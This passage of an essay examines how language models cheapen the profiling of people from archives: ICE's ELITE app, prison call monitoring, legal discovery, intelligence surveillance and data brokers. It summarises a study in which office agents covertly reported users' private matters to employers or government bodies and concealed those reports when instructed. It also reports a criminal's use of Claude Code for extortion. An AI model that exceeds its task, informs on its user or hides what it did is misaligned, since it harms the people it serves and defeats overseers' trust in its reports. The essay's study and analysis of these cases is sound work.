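The objection is sound for outsiders and for data that is actually locked, but weaker for data that is for sale, since Paleka and colleagues' agent used commercial databases that any customer can query. Even when data is free to all, the time it takes to read could be the obstacle. In *The Cost of Comprehension*, the blogger astral100 describes an agent that compiled someone's political profile within minutes from public social media posts. Anyone could have done the same before, but reading 2,000 posts at five seconds each takes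 almost three hours. A model would read them for about a cent at the low price.

Archive holders already have access to their records, so they are limited mostly by the time it takes to read them. The New York Times had the whole Epstein release, but its journalists could read only a small part of it in the first weeks. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes a documentary team that used agents to go through ten thousand Russian social media posts, which the journalists might not otherwise have had time to do. Intelligence agencies are a larger case, though harder to document. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret.

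The council is in the same position. Pickard's protection was that reading the archive cost about $1 million, and it now costs about $11,500.

The council had already scanned its letters, but some holders still have theirs in boxes. Someone has to unfold and photograph each page before a model can read it, then refile it, and that work has not become 13 times cheaper each year.

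## How governments and police use it

Governments hold very large archives about people, and they have the staff and legal powers to act on what they find. The best public evidence of how they use language models comes from the United States, where federal law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. The inventories leave out classified and sensitive uses, so they show far more about immigration enforcement than about espionage.

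Other evidence comes from courts, leaks, insiders and guesswork. Roughly in order of strength:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official inventories | That an agency admits using a tool for a stated purpose | The agency writes the description and may leave tools out |
| Sworn testimony and court findings | What officers did in the case before the court | Lawyers ask only about their own case |
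| Leaked internal documents | How the agency described a tool to its staff | The document may be old or cover features that nobody uses |
| Unnamed officials | What insiders see, if several of them agree | Readers can't check who they are |
| Inference from budgets, contracts and speeches | That an agency wants a capability or probably has it | It doesn't show use |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the US border and immigration agencies, listed 238 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, accounted for 51 of them, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Nextgov also reports that the DHS inspector general had found 66 uses missing from the department's mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition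 system. When Hendrix (2026) examined the new inventory for *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, more than 80% of its risk management fields appeared to be empty.

Contract notices are weaker evidence. CDO Magazine's *ICE Seeks AI Platform to Track a Million Individuals* (2025) reports that in June 2025 ICE asked suppliers about a platform that could track up to a million people. The request doesn't show that ICE bought one.

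### ELITE and its language model

ICE's deportation officers use an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), built by the data analysis company Palantir. The app's DHS inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes one use of a language model, which is to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants. The addresses are often in text that is hard to read, and officers lose time finding them. The model is commercial and was not trained on ICE data. Software adds the addresses to "leads", the records of people whom officers might arrest, and officers decide which leads to pursue. According to DHS, the tool began operating on 7 June 2025.

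The model extracts a single field, the person's current home address. A rap sheet can also include the place of an arrest and homes the person left years ago, so a model that picks the wrong address could lead officers to a stranger's home. The entry gives no error rate.

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* (Cox, 2026) described a leaked user guide for the app, and the site later published a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. An officer opens a map of possible targets and selects a person. The app then displays a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and full address. It also shows the source of the address and an "address confidence score" out of 100. Two examples in the guide are 98.95 and 77.25.

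The sources include the immigration service, the Department of Health and Human Services and CLEAR, which is probably a data product that Thomson Reuters sells. Fortune (2026) reports that ELITE takes in data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid patients gave their addresses to get medical care, much as Joan Pickard mentioned her chemotherapy to get her bins collected.

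Most of this needs no language model:

| Step | What does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an address in the text of a rap sheet or warrant | A language model | Official inventory |
| Gathering one person's addresses from several agencies | Probably ordinary record linkage | The leaked guide names the sources; the method is an inference |
| Scoring each address | A formula that uses the source and the age of the data | Leaked guide; the formula is not public |
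| Plotting people on a map | A database query | Leaked guide and sworn testimony |
| Choosing whom to arrest | Officers | Official inventory and sworn testimony |

Government databases already held names, photographs, birth dates and immigration numbers, and ordinary software could link those databases. The language model adds people or newer addresses from documents that the older software could not read. DHS doesn't publish how many leads depend on those addresses. If Palantir's model supplier withdrew, ELITE would probably lose some leads but keep working.

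The confidence score is based on an address's source and age, neither of which shows whether ELITE has mistakenly merged two people's records. If the health department updated a patient's address last week and ELITE attached it to another man with the same name, the address could score highly in the wrong dossier. Even with a well-calibrated score, many lower-scoring addresses would be wrong, including about nine of 40 that scored 77.25 in one apartment complex.

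Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found no public information on ELITE's accuracy, its precise data sources or its safeguards for human review. They also found no public record of the agreement between agencies that US law requires for certain kinds of computer matching, though it is unclear whether ELITE falls under that law. ICE pays private investigators and bounty hunters to help verify addresses, Cox reports, so it doesn't rely on the score alone. The legal group Just Futures Law has sued for ICE's communications with Palantir and its training material, according to 404 Media.

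### Why DHS rated it "not high-impact"

A White House memo requires agencies to assess and monitor "high-impact" AI. The memo, quoted in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. It presumes that law enforcement uses qualify, but officials can overrule that presumption, as DHS did for 49 of its 238 AI uses, including the ELITE app. DHS reasoned that the app's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and that officers validate them and base enforcement on a full investigation.

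Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues see a conflict between this description and the reporting on ELITE, which is real but narrower than it looks. "Limited to normalized address data" fairly describes the language model's output, but not an app that displays photographs and maps. Because an inventory of AI concentrates on the AI component, the ordinary software that assembles the dossier can escape assessment. An inspector would learn more by assessing everything the officer sees.

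Officials' argument about human review has some force. If officers check each address against its source, the model's mistakes do little more than waste time. A court in Oregon has heard evidence on whether officers do this.

### Officers' testimony in Oregon

In *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, immigrants challenged ICE's practice of arresting people in Oregon without warrants. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarises Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026. One officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps". It mapped people with an "immigration nexus", a term that could include people who had merely dealt with the immigration authorities once, even those who had immigrated legally and become citizens. An officer also testified that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". This was an impression and not a measured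 error rate, but officers had good reason to know how accurate the leads were.

The opinion describes an operation in the town of Woodburn, where the Portland field office sent a team to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". An officer called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Agents read out number plates at random, and a colleague looked them up in a database. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, the team followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner.

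An officer then photographed the lead plaintiff and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The first search returned a "similar person" and the second returned somebody else. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

ELITE appears to have helped ICE decide which places to visit, although the summary does not show that it picked this complex. The language model's role is unknown, and it may have played none. The case still weakens DHS's assurance, because officers under pressure to make arrests treated a match on the van, the owner or the driver as a match on all three. An investigation would have checked each separately.

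According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, the judge barred warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the agent first has probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant arrives. He also ordered reports on such arrests every thirty days, but did not restrict the app. The government had argued that a January memo already told agents to make and document that judgment, and it appealed in April 2026.

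### Who can open the files, and who is in them

In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) cites five ICE officials who said every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE. One officer said new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. Readers can't question these officials, but they work in different parts of the country and agree that unvetted officers are on the job. DHS and Palantir did not respond to Loftus, who also reports that the government never published a privacy assessment for the app.

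ICE has also considered adding voter data to ELITE. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained internal reports by Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, through a freedom of information lawsuit. A July 2026 report lists voter data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE", according to *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026). ICE had received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department, and a DHS official had received another 48.4 million from other sources. *Records show ICE reviewed tens of millions of voter records* (Cohen, Herb and Sneed, 2026) links the records to a DHS search for noncitizen voters.

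The documents show that there was a plan to load the data, but not that anybody carried it out. The plan would severely test entity resolution, because nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen. If the matching software wrongly linked one voter in 10,000 to a noncitizen, the Justice Department's records alone would produce about 5,000 false suspects.

In Maine, people who had watched ICE at work sued over how agents treated them. *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that agents routinely photographed observers' faces and number plates and made investigative records about them. According to the motion, border officers later detained one observer and her spouse because of such a record, and an agent labelled others "professional protestors". The plaintiffs' claims rest partly on evidence that the government had to hand over,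 but that evidence covered only two of the 24 ICE teams in the operation, so it can't show how common the practice was.

The government had earlier told the court that the case concerned a few officers whose threats were empty and against policy. ICE denies keeping a database of protesters, though officials have acknowledged collecting information on some of them (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). It is also unclear which system holds the records. Knutson places them in ELITE, while Chen (2026), in *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*, refers more loosely to a Palantir database. Palantir also makes ICE's case management system, which could hold them instead. In either system, agents made the records themselves. A dossier can do harm without a language model, and a model could later search the notes that agents type by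 hand.

### Tips from the public

ICE's tip line uses a language model on every web tip. In DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the language of the tip, and recommends a case category from HSI's fixed list. Palantir supplies this system too, and it began operating on 2 May 2025. DHS rated it not high-impact.

Sorting tips is the use for which officials have their best case. Analysts used to read and sort every tip by hand, and an urgent one could wait behind hundreds of trivial ones. A model that moves a tip about a kidnapping to the front of the queue may save someone, and it can't invent a category because it must choose from a fixed list.

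The weak point is what analysts see first. Had R. Osei's email about 14 Mill Lane reached such a tip line, a one-line summary might have kept the husband's drinking and dropped Colin's "reckons". An analyst who reads only English would have to click a button to translate the full tip, and might not if busy. If the model puts an urgent tip in a routine category, nobody is likely to notice until an analyst reaches it in the usual way. An inspector could measure how often this happens by having analysts read a random sample of low-priority tips before they see the model's summaries.

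### Seized phones

Police call copying a phone's contents an "extraction". This happens before extraction in the sense of filling in fields. ICE has an $11 million contract with Cellebrite, whose equipment unlocks phones and copies everything on them, including messages, photographs and location history, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency, searched 14,899 devices between April and June 2025.

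A leaked list of 115 systems available to ICE investigators in May 2024 includes a tool that searches many copied phones at once and shows the connections between them. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* also describes commercial services on the list that link names, addresses and phone numbers. Most of the tools for assembling a person's file therefore existed before ELITE. DHS's 2025 inventory adds AI for reviewing data from mobile devices. Immigration Impact reports that ICE also has an older tool that looks for leads in large volumes of email, video and audio.

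The volume of messages explains the demand for language models. If Customs and Border Protection had copied all 14,899 devices, and each held 50,000 messages, a model priced at 10 cents per million tokens could process them all for about $4,500. At five seconds a message, one person would need almost 70 hours to read the messages on a single device.

Most of what a model would find on a phone concerns people other than the phone's owner. Friends and relatives wrote half of the messages, and no officer stopped them or had any reason to search them. A targeted search of one phone becomes a small bulk search when software links its contacts to other phones that police have copied.

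DHS classed earlier tools that translate and extract information from emails and phones as having no impact on rights, because a person reads the output. Just Security objects that the information can still enter an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results. A reviewer can check the messages that a chat summary cites, but would have to read the whole chat to find any that it left out.

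### The FBI and other police

The FBI had 50 uses of AI in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Those it rates as low-impact include summarisation, transcription, redaction and data extraction, which are most of the steps in building a dossier. It rates nine others as high-impact, including facial recognition. The Justice Department withheld some entries from the inventory. When the inventory came out, the FBI had not finished the required assessments of bias, safety and performance, and agencies had until April 2026 to bring their high-impact tools up to a minimum standard. The deadline does not apply to a transcription tool rated as low-impact, even if it writes the wrong name in a witness interview.

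Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained to FEDagent that the descriptions were too ambiguous to tell how good the tools are or who audits them. The inventory lists each tool separately, so it doesn't show whether the FBI combines its summaries into files on people.

Local detectives can buy similar tools. In 2025 Cellebrite announced that its Guardian software, which stores and shares evidence, could use generative AI to summarise and translate chats. The company quoted a detective who said it had helped link a series of parcel thefts to an international crime ring, but a success story chosen by the supplier is weak evidence of accuracy.

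Independent tests exist only for related tasks. Models extracted facts much less accurately from patients' messages than from police reports, and chat logs are more like patients' messages. On the simulated Allentown records, models confused being present with taking part. That mistake would be more dangerous with chat logs, which are full of people who were merely present. Before a police force relies on software to summarise phones, it should have detectives read a sample of phones in full and count what the software missed, misattributed or made up.

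### Intelligence agencies abroad

Almost all the evidence about British intelligence agencies' use of AI is indirect. Privacy International studied the UK using leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements, and judges that the agencies' AI can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The most direct evidence is a 2024 statement by the heads of the CIA and MI6, the American and British foreign intelligence services. They wrote that AI helped with tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and with finding important information in a mass of data.

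Privacy International also points to an extra £330 million over four years for a government fund that invests in security technology, and to a reported 2021 contract for Amazon to host the agencies' data. The funding and the contract would look much the same whether the agencies were translating foreign newspapers or profiling British residents. The group's firmer finding is that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning which the agencies are doing.

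In March 2025 the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported, largely from unnamed sources, that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. Sources said the unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it monitored. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the unit had used it. Microsoft later cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

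The New York Times's Engine searches an archive and cites a document for each finding, so a reporter can open it. A model trained on millions of calls may answer a question about a man in Nablus without being able to point to any call, and it may confuse him with others who have the same name. It might still be useful for understanding spoken Arabic dialects, which general models have handled poorly. The risk to individuals depends heavily on whether analysts use the model to translate calls or as a source of information about people.

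The best-documented case in China is older than today's language models. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. The app fed a central system that combined personal details with records of people's movements and behaviour, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Using too much electricity could get someone flagged. This is stronger evidence than most leaks because the researchers examined the software itself. The system applied rules that people had written to data that officers entered in forms, a method that was harder to use on letters and conversations. OpenAI has since banned accounts that asked ChatGPT for help designing surveillance systems for China.

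### The query rules in Section 702

American rules on intercepted communications are based on assumptions about how analysts search. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The programme had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. The NSA also collects what Americans write or say to those targets, and it has refused to estimate how many Americans this affects. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the programme continued under approvals that a special court had already given.

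Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models weaken three of the protections for those Americans.

The restrictions on searching for Americans apply when an analyst types in an American's name, email address or other identifier, and the system records the term. A language model can search by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can identify an American whose messages never contain the word "protest". Because no one typed that person's name, the system records a question about a protest but no search for an American.

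Masking replaces an American's name in a report with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request that somebody reviews. A language model may instead work out the name from details in several reports, much as Lermen and colleagues' agent did with interview transcripts. The guess could be wrong, and the agency would have no request on file.

Retention rules require agencies to delete most unreviewed data on Americans after five years, unless an official certifies that it has foreign intelligence value. Agencies used to have too few reviewers to write justifications for keeping much of it. A language model could draft justifications for enormous numbers of messages for officials to sign.

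The argument about searches is the strongest, because it holds even if the model makes no mistakes. The argument about masking depends on how often a model guesses correctly, and nobody has published that figure for intelligence reports. The argument about retention holds only if officials would sign whatever they received. All three describe what agencies could do. The special court's analysis of AI, if it has written one, remains classified, so there is no public evidence that the NSA searches Americans' messages in this way. The worry is reasonable given the FBI's history. The court found the FBI's violations of the existing search rules "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people whom police had arrested at protests.

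Language models can interpret slang and allusion across thousands of messages, which could help the NSA understand the foreigners it is supposed to watch. The intelligence agencies have directed that such tools must let analysts meet existing standards, which require a source for each claim in a finished report. Just Security doubts that language models can meet these standards, because they generate text from patterns in their training data. That doubt is justified for a model that answers from memory, but it is too sweeping for a system that retrieves documents and quotes them, because a program can check each quotation against the original.

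The search rule could still apply if agencies changed what triggers it. A system could log each time a model shows an analyst an American's message, whatever the analyst typed. The log would still omit Americans whose messages the model processed but did not show.

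## How companies and criminals use it

Unlike federal agencies, American companies don't have to publish lists of their AI tools, so outsiders learn about them mostly from lawsuits, contracts, advertising and the press. That evidence is much better for some uses than for others.

| Use | Archive | What the software extracts | Who sees it | Best evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal discovery | Employees' emails, chats and files | Whether each document falls within the other side's request | Lawyers on both sides | Court rulings |
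| Prison call monitoring | Recorded calls and messages | Transcripts, keywords, speakers, suspected threats | Prison staff and investigators | Public contracts, companies' statements |
| Workplace monitoring | Staff chats and files | Mood, misconduct, private plans | Managers | Press reports on chat scanning; only a demonstration for AI agents |
| Data brokers and people search | Public records and purchased data | Addresses, relatives, court cases | Paying customers | Regulators' and court cases |
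| Extortion | Stolen files | Sensitive records, what the victim can afford | The criminals | A model developer's account of its own customer |

### Legal discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company's lawyers collect the files of the employees involved and decide which documents are "responsive", meaning covered by the request. Since 2012 courts have accepted technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and sorts the rest. A language model can start from a written description of the request, without such examples.

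*Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes the first federal decision to accept a language model's choices as final. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company used 25 keyword searches to narrow several terabytes of data from 19 employees, then gave what remained to aiR, a review tool from the software company Relativity. People checked only samples of the results. The plaintiffs did not object to the model, but they asked how many documents it had got wrong and how many people had checked it. The judge refused to order LinkedIn to answer because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency. A deficiency is hard to show without those figures, since the opposing side can't see the documents that the software rejected.

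Parties can agree to different rules in advance. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) cites *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides adopted a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of review.

The best public measurement comes from the law firm Redgrave, which compared aiR with a 24-person team on 45,004 documents from an opioid maker's archive. The team used older software that learns from reviewers' decisions. An independent expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

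| In the sample of 1,000 | aiR | Review team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Documents selected | about 224 | about 120 |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, predicted that every vendor would soon be showing customers the recall figures. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the older software and aiR comparable. The team's score had counted only documents that the software picked and a junior lawyer approved, whereas aiR's choices needed no approval. When Cormack and Grossman required lawyers' approval for both, the older software found 64% of the relevant documents and aiR 59.5%. Without that approval, the older software found 97.2% and aiR 88%, but the older software selected about three-quarters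 of the collection to do so.

The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software that needed their approval could score much higher. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior lawyers had accepted. Such disagreement is normal. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked responsive. By the same measure, an archivist who judged the same documents twice reached 60% to 81% agreement with their own earlier decisions. An 88% recall therefore means that aiR found 88% of the documents that one expert would have chosen.

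Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It did about as well as aiR, and training took eight seconds on ordinary hardware once other software had converted the documents to numbers. They have an interest in that result, just as Relativity has an interest in the claim, made in its *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, that aiR cuts lawyers' review time by about 98%. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman what it charges for extra use, so outsiders can't check whether aiR also saves money.

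Precision matters more than recall to the employees whose emails are in the collection. The expert would have held back about 160 of the 224 documents that aiR selected in the sample. At that rate, aiR would select about 7,200 irrelevant documents from the whole collection, and any of them could contain an employee's private remarks.

Legal discovery involves labelling documents rather than people, so it doesn't produce a dossier by itself. But it does give an archive to an opponent who can also afford a model. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, complains that opposing parties and the government sometimes act as though AI had removed most of the burden of discovery. If judges accepted that argument, companies would have to collect messages and phones from more people.

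### Prison phone calls

Prisoners and their families talk about money, illness, children and court cases on phone lines they know are recorded. Most of the recordings used to go unheard because prisons had too few staff to listen.

LEO Technologies, a Texas company, sells prisons a system called Verus. It transcribes calls with Amazon's software and looks for coded language, relationships and threats, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* reports that the bureau chose LEO after seeking a way to score risks and map links between people across its 120 institutions. By LEO's own count, Verus has processed more than 4.2 billion minutes of communications.

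Verus cost 8 cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour, at volume, according to an undated listing on AWS Marketplace. That is more than 13 times what OpenAI charged for Whisper in 2023, so transcription probably accounts for little of the price.

Prisons tend to find new uses for these systems once they have them. The sheriff of Suffolk County, New York, asked for $700,000 in federal money to fight gangs and violent crime, but the jail scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month on a much wider range of subjects, according to the Star's *'Scary and chilling': AI surveillance takes US prisons by storm* (2021). Listening to that much would take sixty people working full-time. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) reports that at least three states used Verus during the pandemic to search for calls that mentioned coronavirus. That may have helped track outbreaks,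 but it also put prisoners' health in the hands of security staff.

The purpose of the software has changed too. LEO once said that Verus looked only at the words and not at the caller's identity, in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from LEO Technologies*. In July 2026 it launched Verus Voice AI, which compares the voice on a call with that of the prisoner whose PIN was used to pay for it. Prisoners do swap and steal PINs, so correcting the name on a call could keep someone else's words out of a prisoner's file. But Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, notes that LEO also invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for it. The company offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified".

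Matching calls to prisoners by voice instead of name is a form of entity resolution, and a false match files a stranger's call under a prisoner's name. LEO says qualified staff review every finding before anyone acts on it. An inspector should ask how many matches the reviewers reject, because if they never reject any, the review is probably a formality.

Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, has trained models on its recordings of prisoners' calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one model built from seven years of calls in Texas prisons. By late 2025 Securus had been testing a broader model for about a year at places it would not name. Its president, Kevin Elder, said the software could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated" and could also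 analyze video calls, texts and emails. Human agents decide how to respond to what the software flags.

Elder's description is a vendor's claim and comes with no error rate. If few calls involve planning a crime, even a low rate of false alarms would make most of the flags wrong. Prison slang, jokes and anger probably make false flags more common than they would be in ordinary conversation.

Training a model on seven years of prison calls uses everyone's calls, including those of relatives who were never suspected of anything, whereas a search can be limited to one prisoner under investigation. Callers hear a warning about recording, but Prison Phone Justice points out that they probably don't know a company may train a model on what they say.

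Callers may also pay for the monitoring. In a December rule, the FCC (2025), which regulates American phone companies, set new limits on call prices that account for all the safety and security expenses prison phone companies reported. Those expenses include call monitoring, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps*. In Prison Phone Justice's example, the limit for state prisons rises from 6 cents a minute to 11.

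The best-documented failure involves calls between prisoners and their lawyers, which prisoners have a right to keep confidential. Lawsuits in several states allege that Securus recorded such calls. The company has settled some of these suits and denies recording protected calls on purpose. Recordings that once went unheard do more damage when software transcribes everything. Immigration detention may come next. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE has asked suppliers about using voice to identify detainees and the people they phone. ICE told suppliers it had not yet decided how long to keep the voice profiles, according to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026).

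### Employers

Employers already scan staff chats. CNBC reported in February 2024 that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were among the customers of Aware, a company whose software analyses workplace messages for mood, bullying and other risks. Aware said that its analytics product showed managers results for groups, not named employees, but that a separate tool for investigations could name people. Even without names, a manager may be able to tell who is who in a group as small as five.

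An AI agent, a program in which a model can open files and send messages by itself, can read much more than a chat scanner can. It has access to whatever the worker can read, including drafts and calendars. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows what an employer could do with one. In a staged case, a PhD student used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, on an account that the student's adviser controlled, and asked for a summary of outstanding work. The agent found a job offer from a start-up among the files and, following an instruction the student couldn't see, sent the adviser a message that mentioned it. The researchers played both parts and know of no real employer who has done this.

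They then tested ten models in 303 invented workplaces that contained something to report. Each workplace had eleven documents, and the agent's only task was to summarise them. The things to report ranged from hidden product hazards to a worker's job search, politics or religion.

Six of the ten models sometimes sent reports without being told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90% of the scenarios and GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, while the other four of the six rarely did. In 36% of its runs on private matters, Gemini wrote to a government body about the employer's surveillance of staff. This doesn't protect the worker, since Gemini often reported the worker too.

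The researchers then had another model rewrite the agent's instructions to favour reporting, which cost less than $12. With the new instructions, nine of the ten models reported 75% to 97% of the scenarios, although the instructions had been tuned on only one model. When users asked four of the models whether they had contacted anyone, all answered truthfully. After the researchers added an instruction to conceal the reports, the models admitted fewer than 10% of them. The emails lowered the quality of the summaries by at most 1.8 points out of 100, so a worker would be unlikely to notice anything wrong with the work.

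The results show that ordinary models will inform on their users when the organisation tells them to, but they are weaker evidence of how accurate the reports would be. Most models made no reports in any of the 27 harmless workplaces, but the researchers had used those same workplaces to tune the instructions. In each of the remaining workplaces, five of the eleven documents contained evidence of the issue, whereas a real employee's files might contain one ambiguous email among thousands. An agent could easily mistake a friend's CV for a sign that its user is leaving.

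### Data brokers and people search

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it. People-search services sell it one person at a time, and background-check firms sell reports to employers and landlords. Their archives are mostly tables, such as property registers and court indexes, so ordinary matching software builds the profiles. A language model can add facts from the text of court files and turn a list of records into a readable summary. There is little public evidence on how accurate these summaries are. The main danger is that a fluent summary can present a doubtful match as fact. For example, it might say "She was evicted in 2019", where a table might have shown that the eviction record had a different middle name.

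In February 2025 California's privacy agency announced that Background Alert, which had advertised profiles compiled from billions of public records, would close until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine. The company had failed to register as a data broker, so the agency did not have to decide whether the profiles were accurate. Since January 2026 Californians have been able to use a single request to ask all registered brokers to delete their personal data, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August.

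The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The Act requires reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate and lets people dispute mistakes. People-search services commonly tell customers not to use their reports for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, and on that basis treat themselves as not covered by the Act.

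### Criminals with stolen files

Like the council clerk, a thief who copies an organisation's files has to find the valuable parts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. By Anthropic's account, the model helped the criminal break in and choose which data to take. It then went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

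Anthropic could see the requests its customer sent, so this is good evidence of what the model did. It is weaker evidence of the results, because a developer can't see whether victims paid. The criminal demanded money from organisations, so the model needed to profile their finances more than the people in their files. Extorting those people one by one used to be slow work, but it is more practical now that a model can read the files quickly and cheaply.

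The evidence about Mexico is thinner. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites a report that attackers used Claude Code to break into government systems and steal records about more than 100 million people. According to that report, the tool did most of the planning and carried out most of the attack, but Hussain cautions that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. Even if the report is correct, it doesn't show that anyone has compiled files on the people affected. If the data came from government databases, ordinary software could compile the files without a language model.

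### Who pays for the mistakes

On the earlier figures, a profile costs about 10 cents to compute and $10 to check by hand. If one profile in a hundred contains a serious error, and a check always catches it, the company spends $1,000 to prevent each error. Checking saves the company money only if the average error would cost it more than that. A tenant can lose a home over a wrong eviction record, but the company loses money only if the tenant finds out and complains or sues.

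People with false information in their files may not be able to recover damages, even if they sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the alert. The class action covered 8,185 people, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false alerts. The company owed the other 6,332 nothing for the false alerts in their files.

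Some customers demand more accurate dossiers. A lender loses business when it turns away good borrowers, so it has a reason to pay for accuracy. But a landlord with twenty applicants for one flat loses almost nothing by rejecting the wrong person. An extortionist needs even less accuracy, because a victim may pay to stop the release of files that nobody has read properly.

Discovery is the exception, since the opposing side has lawyers and a strong interest in finding missing documents, though much less interest in whether the company handed over an employee's irrelevant emails. Prisoners have the least leverage, because the prison chooses the phone company and they can't switch.

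## Deciding which uses to refuse

R. Osei's email about 14 Mill Lane gave the model a record of shouting at the Pickards' home and a police car outside. A reporter investigating whether the council ignored signs of domestic violence would want that record. So would Joan Pickard's lawyer, if Joan sued the council for giving her husband her new phone number, and a housing officer who wanted to evict her as a noisy tenant. All three could send the model the same email and the same list of fields and get the same answer. A rule that forbade or allowed extracting facts about named people would therefore either stop all three or help all three.

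A useful rule therefore has to depend on things that the email doesn't contain.

### Five questions

Whether to refuse a request depends partly on how the customer chose the people and how many there are. A detective who suspects one man can give a reason, which a judge can reject, but nobody can give a separate reason for each of a million people. The number of false matches also grows with the number of files. The count should include only the people the model makes files on, because even a targeted search can require it to read the whole archive.

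Whether to refuse depends partly on the customer's right to hold the archive. A warrant or court order limits what its holder may do with the material, and a thief has no right to it. But lawful possession does not justify every use, as Pickard's letters show, so it also helps to ask whether the people who supplied the facts could have expected the facts to be used this way.

A request to extract one specific field is easier to judge than a request for anything of interest. Guessing someone's religion, politics or health needs a stronger justification than extracting recorded statements, because people can't prevent guesses by keeping quiet. Extracting only a few fields can still do harm. ELITE's language model extracts only addresses, and immigration officers use them to find people to arrest.

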